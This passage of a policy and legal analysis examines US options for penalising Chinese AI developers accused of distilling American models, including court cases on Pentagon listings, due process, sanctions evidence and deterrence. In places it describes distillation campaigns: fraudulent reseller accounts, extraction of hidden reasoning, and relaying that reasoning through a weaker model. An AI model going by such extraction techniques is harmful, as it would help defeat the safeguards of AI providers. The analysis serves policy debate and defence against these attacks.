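| Luokung, digital maps | May 2021 | It defined "affiliated with" too broadly | Injunction |
| WuXi AppTec, drug research | August 2026 | It misread its own sources | Injunction; removed from the list in November |
| DJI, drones | August 2026, partly reversing a 2025 loss | It had redacted one whole part of its reasoning, and the lower court filled the gap with other evidence | Still listed; the lower court must look again |
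| Hesai, laser sensors | August 2026, reversing a 2025 loss | It gave no notice and did not show Hesai the evidence first | Still listed; the Pentagon must hear Hesai's reply |

The Pentagon's two-page file on Xiaomi relied on the company's investment in 5G and AI and on a state award to its founder, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's decision in *Xiaomi Corporation v. Department of Defense* (2021). The judge pointed out that every phone maker needs 5G and AI, and that earlier winners of the award included the head of an infant formula company and the maker of a chili sauce.

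The Pentagon cited five facts about Luokung, including a partnership with Huawei, but misspelled the company's name. In *Luokung Technology Corp. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2021), the same judge held that "affiliated with" the Chinese military or government meant common ownership or effective control. The government's lawyer conceded that the government would lose under this definition. Companies can no longer rely on that argument, because in December 2024 Congress defined affiliation as a "close formal or informal association".

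In 2025 another judge in the same court upheld the listings of Hesai and DJI. According to Export Compliance Daily's *DC Court Upholds Hesai's Designation as Chinese Military Company* (2025), he held that a company could be listed even if it did not supply China's defence industry. For a while, the broader law and longer files seemed to have made the Pentagon's listings hard to overturn.

WuXi then won because the Pentagon had made a basic mistake. It claimed that a fund linked to a state-owned aircraft maker held 5.32 per cent of WuXi, but its sources showed that WuXi shares made up 5.32 per cent of the fund. WuXi calculated that the fund held about 0.001 per cent of the company. The Pentagon had also described WuXi as a partner in studies with Chinese military-linked institutions, when the source listed it only as an outside laboratory. In *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense*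 (2026), Chief Judge James Boasberg noted that the same reasoning would make the University of Michigan a Chinese military company, because the source also listed it as the applicant for a study at a hospital affiliated with Peking University, one of the military-linked institutions. The Pentagon removed WuXi from its list on 10 November but kept the right to list it again, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Pentagon Mistook a Fund's Portfolio for a Company's Owner* (2026).

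DJI's appeal shows that judges can accept an inference drawn from a news article if the agency describes its sources correctly. The Pentagon relied on an article reporting that China had recognised DJI as a "National Enterprise Technology Center" and that such centres enjoy subsidies and tax breaks. DJI objected that the article did not show it had received any. In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), the D.C. Circuit found it reasonable to infer that it had. The court also rejected DJI's complaint that the Pentagon had not listed other companies with the same status, such as Volkswagen. A company penalised for distillation would therefore gain little by proving that its competitors distil too.

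### Notice, and who has a right to it

The US Constitution forbids the government to take away liberty or property without "due process", which usually means notice and a chance to respond. The leading case on Chinese-owned companies is *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS*. Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, bought four wind farm companies in Oregon. In 2012 President Obama ordered it to sell them after a review by CFIUS, the government committee that examines foreign investments. According to Eversheds Sutherland, the D.C. Circuit held in 2014 that Ralls was entitled to notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it. *Judge Orders CFIUS to Disclose Unclassified Information to Ralls* reports that a lower court then ordered CFIUS to hand over the unclassified information and consider a written reply. Ralls did not win back its wind farms, because the judges had not questioned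 the president's decision on security itself.

The D.C. Circuit's *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (2026) extended this protection to the Pentagon's list. The judges applied the "stigma-plus" test, which requires that the government damaged a company's reputation and also changed its legal position. Hesai met the test because listed companies automatically lose access to some federal contracts, even though it had not named a contract it wanted. DJI had lost on the same issue four days earlier because its lawyers argued only that the listing had shut it out of its business. The judges rejected that argument because DJI still leads the world drone market.

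A developer on the Entity List could try Hesai's constitutional argument. The stigma-plus test goes back to a 1971 case in which a Wisconsin police chief posted a notice in liquor shops forbidding them to serve a named woman. The Entity List similarly warns suppliers not to sell to a named customer. The government would reply that nobody has a vested right to foreign trade, as the Supreme Court held in 1904, and that a developer with advance notice could stockpile chips. The Pentagon's general fear of evasion was not enough in Hesai's case, but a specific fear of stockpiling might be. The argument is uncertain, but probably better than Changji's.

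The government has an even better reason not to give notice of an asset freeze. A 1974 ruling, which the judges in Hesai's case distinguished, let officials seize a yacht without warning, partly because the owner could have moved it out of reach. Money in a bank account is easier to move than a yacht, and courts have generally let OFAC freeze assets first and hear objections afterwards.

These rights also depend on a connection to the United States. In 1999 the D.C. Circuit held that a foreign organisation with no property or presence in the country has no constitutional rights. The threshold may be low, because two years later an Iranian opposition group qualified with an office in Washington and a claim to a small bank account. The companies accused of distillation would differ widely in how well they meet this test.

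- **A developer with no American office or assets** probably couldn't demand notice. It could still use the APA to challenge sanctions, but if BIS put it on the Entity List, it would have almost nothing to argue in court.
- **A developer with money in an American bank** could argue that the account gives it constitutional rights. If OFAC froze the account, the freeze itself would help to prove that the developer had property in the country.
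- **An American subsidiary** has its own constitutional rights and could object if OFAC froze its assets because of its parent. But it can't pass its rights on to the parent. In 2020 the Supreme Court treated American organisations and their foreign affiliates as separate, and held that the affiliates had no free-speech rights abroad.

Alibaba has enough business in America to make constitutional claims, and has already won a ruling on one. American law penalises Pentagon contractors that share lobbyists with a company on the Pentagon's China blacklist, and Alibaba had parted with dozens of lobbyists as a result. On 26 October 2026 a federal judge in California suspended the restriction for Alibaba, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*. Fakti's *Alibaba wins legal battle against Pentagon* reports that she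 relied on the First Amendment, which protects free speech and the right to petition the government. She left Alibaba on the blacklist because she wanted to see the Pentagon's evidence before ruling on its listing.

### What a distillation file would reveal

Suppose the Treasury sanctions Lantern, the imaginary developer from the earlier example, and Lantern sues under the APA. The Treasury's file contains an American provider's logs of 3,000 accounts, an NSA intercept in which a Lantern engineer orders accounts from a reseller, and a test in which Lantern's model often identifies itself as Claude.

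The logs are not classified, so Lantern's lawyers would normally see at least part of them. Providers worry that the logs may reveal which payment details or habits exposed the accounts. A judge can seal the documents or restrict them to outside lawyers, but the lawyers may need an engineer to explain them. The provider could reduce the risk by giving the Treasury the prompts, dates and payment trail of accounts it has already closed, without the software that found them. The Treasury has to prove who controlled the accounts, not how the provider noticed them, but the same evidence sometimes shows both. For example, if data attached to the requests led the provider to a named engineer, Lantern would learn to remove that data next time.

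The provider has to decide what to share before the Treasury acts, because a court may consider only the reasons the agency gave when it made its decision. The judges in the WuXi and DJI cases ruled against the Pentagon partly because of this rule. If the provider held back its best evidence, the Treasury could not produce it later to defend its decision. But judges usually decide these cases from the written record, so Lantern could not normally question the provider's engineers or demand the provider's training records, as it might if the provider sued Lantern directly.

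Lantern would not see the intercept. IEEPA lets the government show classified evidence to the judge alone, and Congress added a similar rule for the Pentagon's list in 2024. The judge could uphold the sanctions because of a message that Lantern never had a chance to explain. The government could make this fairer by, for example, giving Lantern an unclassified summary or letting a lawyer with a security clearance see the evidence. In 2012 a federal appeals court faulted OFAC for not using such measures in the case of an Oregon charity, but concluded that they would not have changed the outcome.

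Secrecy also makes it harder for a company to win quickly. Boasberg contrasted WuXi's case with a 2021 lawsuit in which the judge refused to suspend sanctions and the evidence might have included a dense classified record. The Pentagon had not relied on classified intelligence in WuXi's case, so no secret evidence could explain its mistakes. But an agency can't win just by redacting its reasons. In DJI's case, the D.C. Circuit sent the dispute back so that the lower court could read the secret explanation and decide whether it was good enough.

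The test of Lantern's model would be the easiest evidence to disclose, since anyone can repeat it. It would also be the weakest because, as with Kimi K3, it could not show how Claude's answers got into the training data. It would help show fraud only if other evidence in the file already tied the accounts to Lantern.

The Treasury's greatest risk would be claiming more than the logs show. One reseller's accounts may serve several developers, as Anthropic found in Alibaba's case. If an official described a reseller's 3,000 accounts as Lantern's own, the mistake would resemble the Pentagon's confusion over the WuXi fund. The Treasury would also be overclaiming if it counted every exchange as training data, or if it listed American models that came out after the model they supposedly helped to train, as the September advisory did. It could much more easily defend a modest claim, such as that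 Lantern knowingly bought access through 400 of the accounts.

BIS could make any of these mistakes in an Entity List decision without a judge reviewing the facts. A provider worried about exposing its detection methods, or an agency with little evidence, therefore has a reason to prefer the Entity List to sanctions, but the public would have less reason to trust the result.

### Americans who use the model

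American users could file their own lawsuit, as WeChat's users did successfully in 2020. They wouldn't need to defend the developer's conduct, and they have First Amendment rights even if the developer has none. Their best argument would be that the government was preventing them from receiving or publishing information.

The Supreme Court's decision in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025) makes that harder. Congress had required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to American app stores and hosting. The court assumed that this affected free speech but unanimously upheld the law. The justices considered the law neutral towards the content of the videos, and such a law survives if it serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and does not restrict much more speech than necessary. The court found that preventing China from collecting data on 170 million American users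 justified the law. It did not rely on the government's classified evidence, and it emphasised that the ruling was narrow.

The government could use the ruling to defend a ban on subscriptions to Lantern's online model. Subscribers send Lantern their prompts and money, and the government would be punishing Lantern for how it got its training data, regardless of the model's output. The ruling offers much less support for a ban on running a copy that an Ohio company has downloaded. That copy sends no prompts to China and earns Lantern nothing. The government could argue that every American user makes Lantern more popular and so rewards distillation, but this is a rather indirect reason to stop a company from using a file it already has.

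Officials could also weaken their case for a ban if they justified it by the model's pro-Beijing answers, because a judge could then treat it as a restriction on content, which courts rarely uphold. In *Rona v. Trump* (2025), Americans defeated a sanctions order concerning the International Criminal Court on this ground. The order had restricted their own speech-based work. A researcher who publishes a modified version of Lantern's model could make a similar claim, but a retailer that uses the model to answer questions about refunds would have a weaker one.

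The users would first have to persuade the court that the case involved speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. Even if the users won, the court would probably protect only their access to the model and leave Lantern's bank account frozen.

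## Why penalties have been held back, and whether they would work

By 5 December 2026 the government had not publicly imposed a penalty for distillation, so no American court had had to review one. It came closest in November, when it listed Megaspeed and Alibaba's subsidiary Apex, but *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that the reason BIS gave was a "significant risk" that the companies would divert advanced chips. Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens* reports that Alibaba called Apex's listing a mistake. The October sanctions connected with Linwei Ding's start-up concerned files stolen from Google, not distillation. Officials have threatened Chinese developers since the spring but have apparently cared more about keeping a trade truce with China.

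### From the April cable to the July warning

On 24 April, the day after the White House memorandum, the State Department sent a cable to its diplomatic posts worldwide. According to The Straits Times' *US State Dept orders global warning about alleged China AI thefts*, the department told diplomats to warn other governments about using models distilled from American ones. The cable named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and the department sent a separate message for diplomats to raise with Beijing. The warning was meant to "lay the groundwork for potential follow-up and outreach". It partly relied on the claim that the campaigns strip safeguards from the resulting models, a claim that a foreign government could test for itself.

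The Straits Times reports that the Commerce Department warned Chinese officials at the July meeting in Chengdu that some of the collection could amount to intellectual property theft, and that the officials made no firm commitments.

Bessent publicly raised the possibility of sanctions on 21 July, according to SiliconANGLE, and then repeated the threat on X, adding Entity List designations. Reuters dates the post to 23 July, but *US says Chinese companies could face sanctions for AI intellectual property theft* (Güldoğan, 2026) had already reported it on the 22nd. Bessent said he supported open-source AI but that "open source is not open season on American IP". He limited the threat to covert, industrial-scale distillation that crosses the line into theft. He did not explain where that line is, so a developer that paid full price through a false account could not tell whether it was at risk.

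China's Commerce Ministry replied on 27 July, telling the United States to stop its "smearing and sanction threats" and promising to take necessary measures in response to any harm, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *China Criticizes US 'Smearing, Sanction Threats' Against Chinese AI Firms* (2026). After the September advisory, the ministry said more specifically that it would take "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI companies, Chen and Li report.

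### Why Commerce did not list DeepSeek

The committee that controls the Entity List approved DeepSeek for listing in 2025, along with the memory chipmaker CXMT and more than 100 other companies. But listings take effect only when the Commerce Department publishes them, and it did not publish these. People familiar with the matter said Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official who oversees BIS, had tried since late 2025 to avoid listing Chinese companies for fear of raising tensions with Beijing, according to The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China’s DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026).

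These sources are anonymous, and BIS did not directly answer questions about the delay. Their account fits the public record, though, because BIS added no companies to the list between October 2025 and the Megaspeed listing. By June the gap was already the longest in more than a decade, according to Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Commerce also delayed listing some companies that had allegedly supplied Russian drones recovered in Poland, so it was not giving AI developers special treatment.

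The decision also reveals little about how officials rate the evidence of distillation, because the committee approved the listing before Anthropic published its accusations in February 2026. A State Department official had already accused DeepSeek of supporting China's military and of using shell companies to obtain restricted chips. The case does show that a vote to list a company is not enough to put the listing into effect. The Huizenga bill would make the committee vote on companies that distil, but Commerce could still delay publishing the result unless Congress also set a deadline for publication.

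The administration was meanwhile letting Chinese companies buy more American chips. Between December 2025 and May 2026 it approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for them, including thousands for Alibaba, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026). According to Anthropic, operators affiliated with Alibaba were already querying Claude on a large scale by the end of that period. Access to American chips is valuable to Alibaba, so Washington could penalise the company by withdrawing it. But a Chinese university that was already on a US export blacklist still managed to buy Nvidia's H200 chips in October, which suggests that a listing is a weaker penalty than it should be when BIS enforces it poorly.

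### Three summits and a truce

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed the truce in South Korea in October 2025, as The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in ‘Truly Great Meeting’* (2025) describes. The truce paused BIS's affiliates rule and China's latest rare earth controls. BIS could still list new companies, but officials seem to have treated a prominent listing as a threat to the truce.

The two presidents then met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November, and they expect to meet again in Miami this month. The meetings were so close together that a penalty at nearly any time might have spoiled the next one. The State Department sent its cable a few weeks before the Beijing visit, and the three agencies published their advisory 16 days before the Washington summit was due to begin. At that summit the presidents extended the truce by two months and agreed to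 set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The published agreements included nothing on distillation.

The administration is also divided. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that when journalists asked Trump about this on 16 November, he said it would be unwise to insult China just before arriving there. Bessent had complained the week before about the Commerce Department's delays in restricting certain Nvidia chips.

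Yet Commerce announced its restrictions on overseas data centres that same day, three days before the presidents met. China's Commerce Ministry said the restrictions violated the leaders' understandings, and it threatened countermeasures. But on 24 November it extended the suspension of its ban on mineral exports to the United States, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). American officials may have been too cautious, because if Beijing kept to the truce after a measure that threatens its developers' supply of computing power, it might also tolerate the listing of a single start-up.

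One reason to doubt this is that the computing rule names no Chinese company, whereas listing DeepSeek would publicly punish one that many Chinese people are proud of. Another is that Beijing may be waiting for the Miami meeting. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thinks China needs to negotiate with the friendlier parts of Trump's team and avoid reimposing its rare earth controls. That works only while Trump can restrain the rest of his team. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, the economist Guo Shan argues that Trump has less room to keep his promises now that the Democrats have won both chambers of Congress.

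### What China could do in return

China's strongest reply would be to stop supplying minerals that American manufacturers need. In December 2024, after the Biden administration tightened its chip controls, China generally banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. All three have uses in semiconductors or military equipment. The US Geological Survey estimates that China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium and mines 36 per cent of the world's antimony.

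China has suspended that ban and its stricter reviews of graphite exports until 27 January 2027. Another part of the 2024 notice, which forbids exports of goods with both civilian and military uses to American military users, remains in force, as Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) explains. Exporters still need licences for the minerals covered by the suspension, so China could slow deliveries without formally ending it.

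The pause on China's newest rare earth controls expires on 10 January, the same day as the American pause on the affiliates rule. To punish the United States for listing Moonshot in December, Beijing could let its pause expire rather than write a new measure. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that on 25 November Washington announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods, which might itself lead Beijing to let the pause expire.

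China can also retaliate against particular companies under its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021. The government may freeze the Chinese assets of people and organisations that help design or carry out what it considers discriminatory measures against China. It may refuse them visas and forbid anyone in China to deal with them. A Chinese company can sue anyone who carries out foreign sanctions against it. For example, if a European bank closed Alibaba's account to satisfy the US Treasury, Alibaba could sue the bank in a Chinese court.

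In October 2024 China used the law against Skydio, an American drone maker that had sold drones to Taiwan. Skydio lost its main source of batteries and had to ration them to one per drone. Anthropic and OpenAI would be harder to hurt in this way, because they don't offer their models in China and probably have few assets there. Retaliation would be more likely to hurt a company such as Apple, which depends on Chinese suppliers but has no part in the dispute. American officials therefore have to weigh the AI developers' losses against possible losses in other industries, which the developers themselves don't have to consider.

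### What a developer stands to gain and lose

A developer that is thinking about a campaign can expect to save time and money. NSA, CISA and FBI analysts believe that distillation has significantly shortened the Chinese companies' development times and reduced their training costs. Against this, the developer has to set the risk of a penalty. A campaign is worth running if:

gain > chance of being identified × chance of a penalty once identified × cost of the penalty

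Suppose a campaign is worth $100 million to a developer and a penalty would cost it $400 million. Officials identify nine out of ten such developers but penalise only one in twenty of those they identify. The expected penalty is 0.9 × 0.05 × $400 million, or $18 million, so the developer goes ahead. The table shows what happens when one of these numbers changes.

| Change | Gain | Expected penalty | Is the campaign worth running? |
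|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | $18 million | Yes |
| Officials identify every developer | $100 million | $20 million | Yes |
| The penalty costs twice as much | $100 million | $36 million | Yes |
| Officials penalise 30 per cent of those they identify | $100 million | $108 million | No |
| Better defences cut the gain | $15 million | $18 million | No |

The numbers are invented, but the first row looks closest to the record so far, with six companies named and none penalised. In this example, better intelligence could raise the chance of identification only from 90 to 100 per cent, while the chance of a penalty could rise twentyfold. Better defences don't require officials to identify anyone or risk the truce.

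The calculation assumes that a developer can escape the penalty by stopping. DeepSeek probably can't, because the committee approved its listing on other grounds. If DeepSeek put its chance of being listed at 30 per cent with distillation and 25 per cent without, distilling would add only five percentage points of risk. With a listing costing $400 million, that is an expected cost of $20 million. Distilling makes no difference to whether the computing restrictions apply, since they cover every company with its headquarters in China.

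Developers also benefit before any penalty arrives. They can train on new answers within weeks, but the agencies took nearly two years to publish their case against DeepSeek, and a penalty doesn't remove what a model has already learned. A start-up that needs a successful release this year to attract investors may not care much about a possible blacklisting in 2028.

### Whether an unused threat still works

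The argument for holding back penalties, which Just Security accepts, is that the threat of them gives officials something to bargain with. The Entity List's rules strengthen this argument. Removing a company takes a unanimous vote, so American negotiators can more easily promise not to list Moonshot than promise to remove it once listed. A threat also does no harm to American businesses that use Chinese models.

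Chinese developers do seem to have noticed. They reportedly asked their industry regulator where the limits lie, which they would have had little reason to do if they expected no consequences. But they may have been worried about their own government rather than Washington.

The published counts show no sign that the early threats reduced the campaigns. Anthropic's largest count, for Alibaba, covers May to July, after the White House memorandum and the State Department's cable. The campaign to extract OpenAI's hidden reasoning peaked within days of Bessent's post, which is too soon to judge the effect of his warning, but three months after the memorandum. The counts Anthropic published in September end in July, so they don't show whether the campaigns shrank later.

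A threat also weakens when the other side learns why nobody has carried it out. After the June report, Chinese developers could reasonably conclude that the committee had been willing to list DeepSeek and that diplomacy had prevented it. Chinese experts called the decision "a positive signal" for relations, according to Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026). A developer might then think that avoiding a listing depended more on the next summit than on whether it stopped distilling.

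Some discretion is justified, but the threat is too vague. Officials could make a smaller demand with a deadline. For example, they could tell Beijing that they will sanction named transfer stations unless, by the end of February, Taobao and Xianyu remove the storefronts that sell access to Claude. Outsiders could easily check whether the storefronts were gone, but not whether Moonshot had kept a promise to stop distilling. Beijing would also find it harder to justify banning gallium exports in response to sanctions on sellers of fraudulent accounts.

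### What has slowed the Chinese developers

The best recent evidence that anything is working is the delay to Z.AI's GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters. But the explanations for the delay come from a single anonymous source, who told Reuters, according to The Business Times, that better safeguards against distillation had already delayed the model and that the new computing restrictions could push its release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

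The timing somewhat supports the first explanation. The computing rule took effect only on 19 November, and data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until February to obtain a licence, so the rule can hardly have caused much of a delay that was already under way. American providers had been strengthening their defences for months. In October, for example, Anthropic introduced a feature that stops customers from altering a conversation's history and separated its older models more strictly from its newer ones, according to Zhou. Campaigns had moved hidden reasoning into another conversation and got a weaker model to write it out, and these changes make that harder.

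But large models are often late for ordinary reasons, and GLM-5.5 is about four times as big as the model behind GLM-5.4. Z.AI is also listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange, and people close to it might prefer to blame American restrictions rather than its own engineers. Z.AI did not immediately respond to Reuters. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* also describes pressure from both the US government and American AI companies, but doesn't separate their effects.

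The estimate for Moonshot is a forecast from a person familiar with its operations, who expects the gap between major releases to grow from about six months to a year or more if the company loses all its overseas computing power. That is the worst case, because BIS has promised to consider licences case by case. The loss would matter more to Moonshot and Alibaba than to some competitors. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told Lin that those two rely more heavily on overseas data centres with advanced Nvidia chips, while Z.AI and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to build systems around its processors.

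These differences could help to separate the causes during 2027 if Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution is right that distillation matters most for smaller updates and computing power matters most for flagship models. If Moonshot's flagships fall behind while DeepSeek's do not, a shortage of overseas chips would be the likelier explanation. If small updates slow down at every company, including those with enough chips, the providers' defences probably explain more of the slowdown. Even then, the companies might adapt. Z.AI says a new design already lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size.

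Chan expects Chinese models to fall further behind leading American ones at first, but thinks the Chinese industry could become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions as it moves to domestic chips. A threat to cut off Nvidia's chips is therefore likely to be more effective in 2027 than in 2030. That favours using it soon, although each use gives Chinese developers another reason to buy from Huawei.

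### Who can be reached

Large companies with foreign business are the easiest to influence. Alibaba has both business abroad and American chip shipments to protect. It disputed Apex's listing and went to court over the Pentagon's blacklist, so it evidently cares about American penalties. It also accounted for most of the exchanges in Anthropic's September counts, so distillation could fall a great deal if a credible threat persuaded Alibaba alone to stop. But Alibaba employs many people and matters to many foreign customers, so a severe penalty on it would also be the most likely to provoke Beijing.

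An asset freeze would hurt DeepSeek and Moonshot less, but Moonshot's need for overseas computing gives the United States some influence over it for now. If DeepSeek's work with Huawei succeeds, the United States will have less influence over it. Better defences against distillation would affect both companies, whether or not they have American assets.

Local police and banks can act against resellers in third countries if those governments cooperate. The US could press them to do so in the way BIS plans to enforce its new chip rule. BIS will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the rule and may respond with import restrictions or tighter export controls, according to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). But threatening Singapore's chip supply over fraudulent Claude accounts would be out of proportion. It would make more sense to give Singapore's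 police evidence of stolen payment cards, which they can investigate under their own laws without taking a position on distillation.

Developers that never contact an American provider are the hardest to reach. Some buy transcripts, as SenseTime allegedly did. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) describes this as especially difficult to stop when the conversations took place through legitimate accounts. Others can learn from a model that was itself distilled. If Moonshot trained Kimi on Claude's answers and then published Kimi's weights, a second developer could download Kimi, train on its answers and pick up some of Claude's abilities without opening any false accounts. The second developer might not know where those abilities came from.

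Some of the developers who learn second-hand from distilled models are American. Tom's Hardware, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that Thinking Machines used models including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its own model, Inkling. Penalising everyone who benefits from a distilled model could therefore affect American developers too, but if the penalty covered only those who ran the original campaign, anyone could still learn from the published models.
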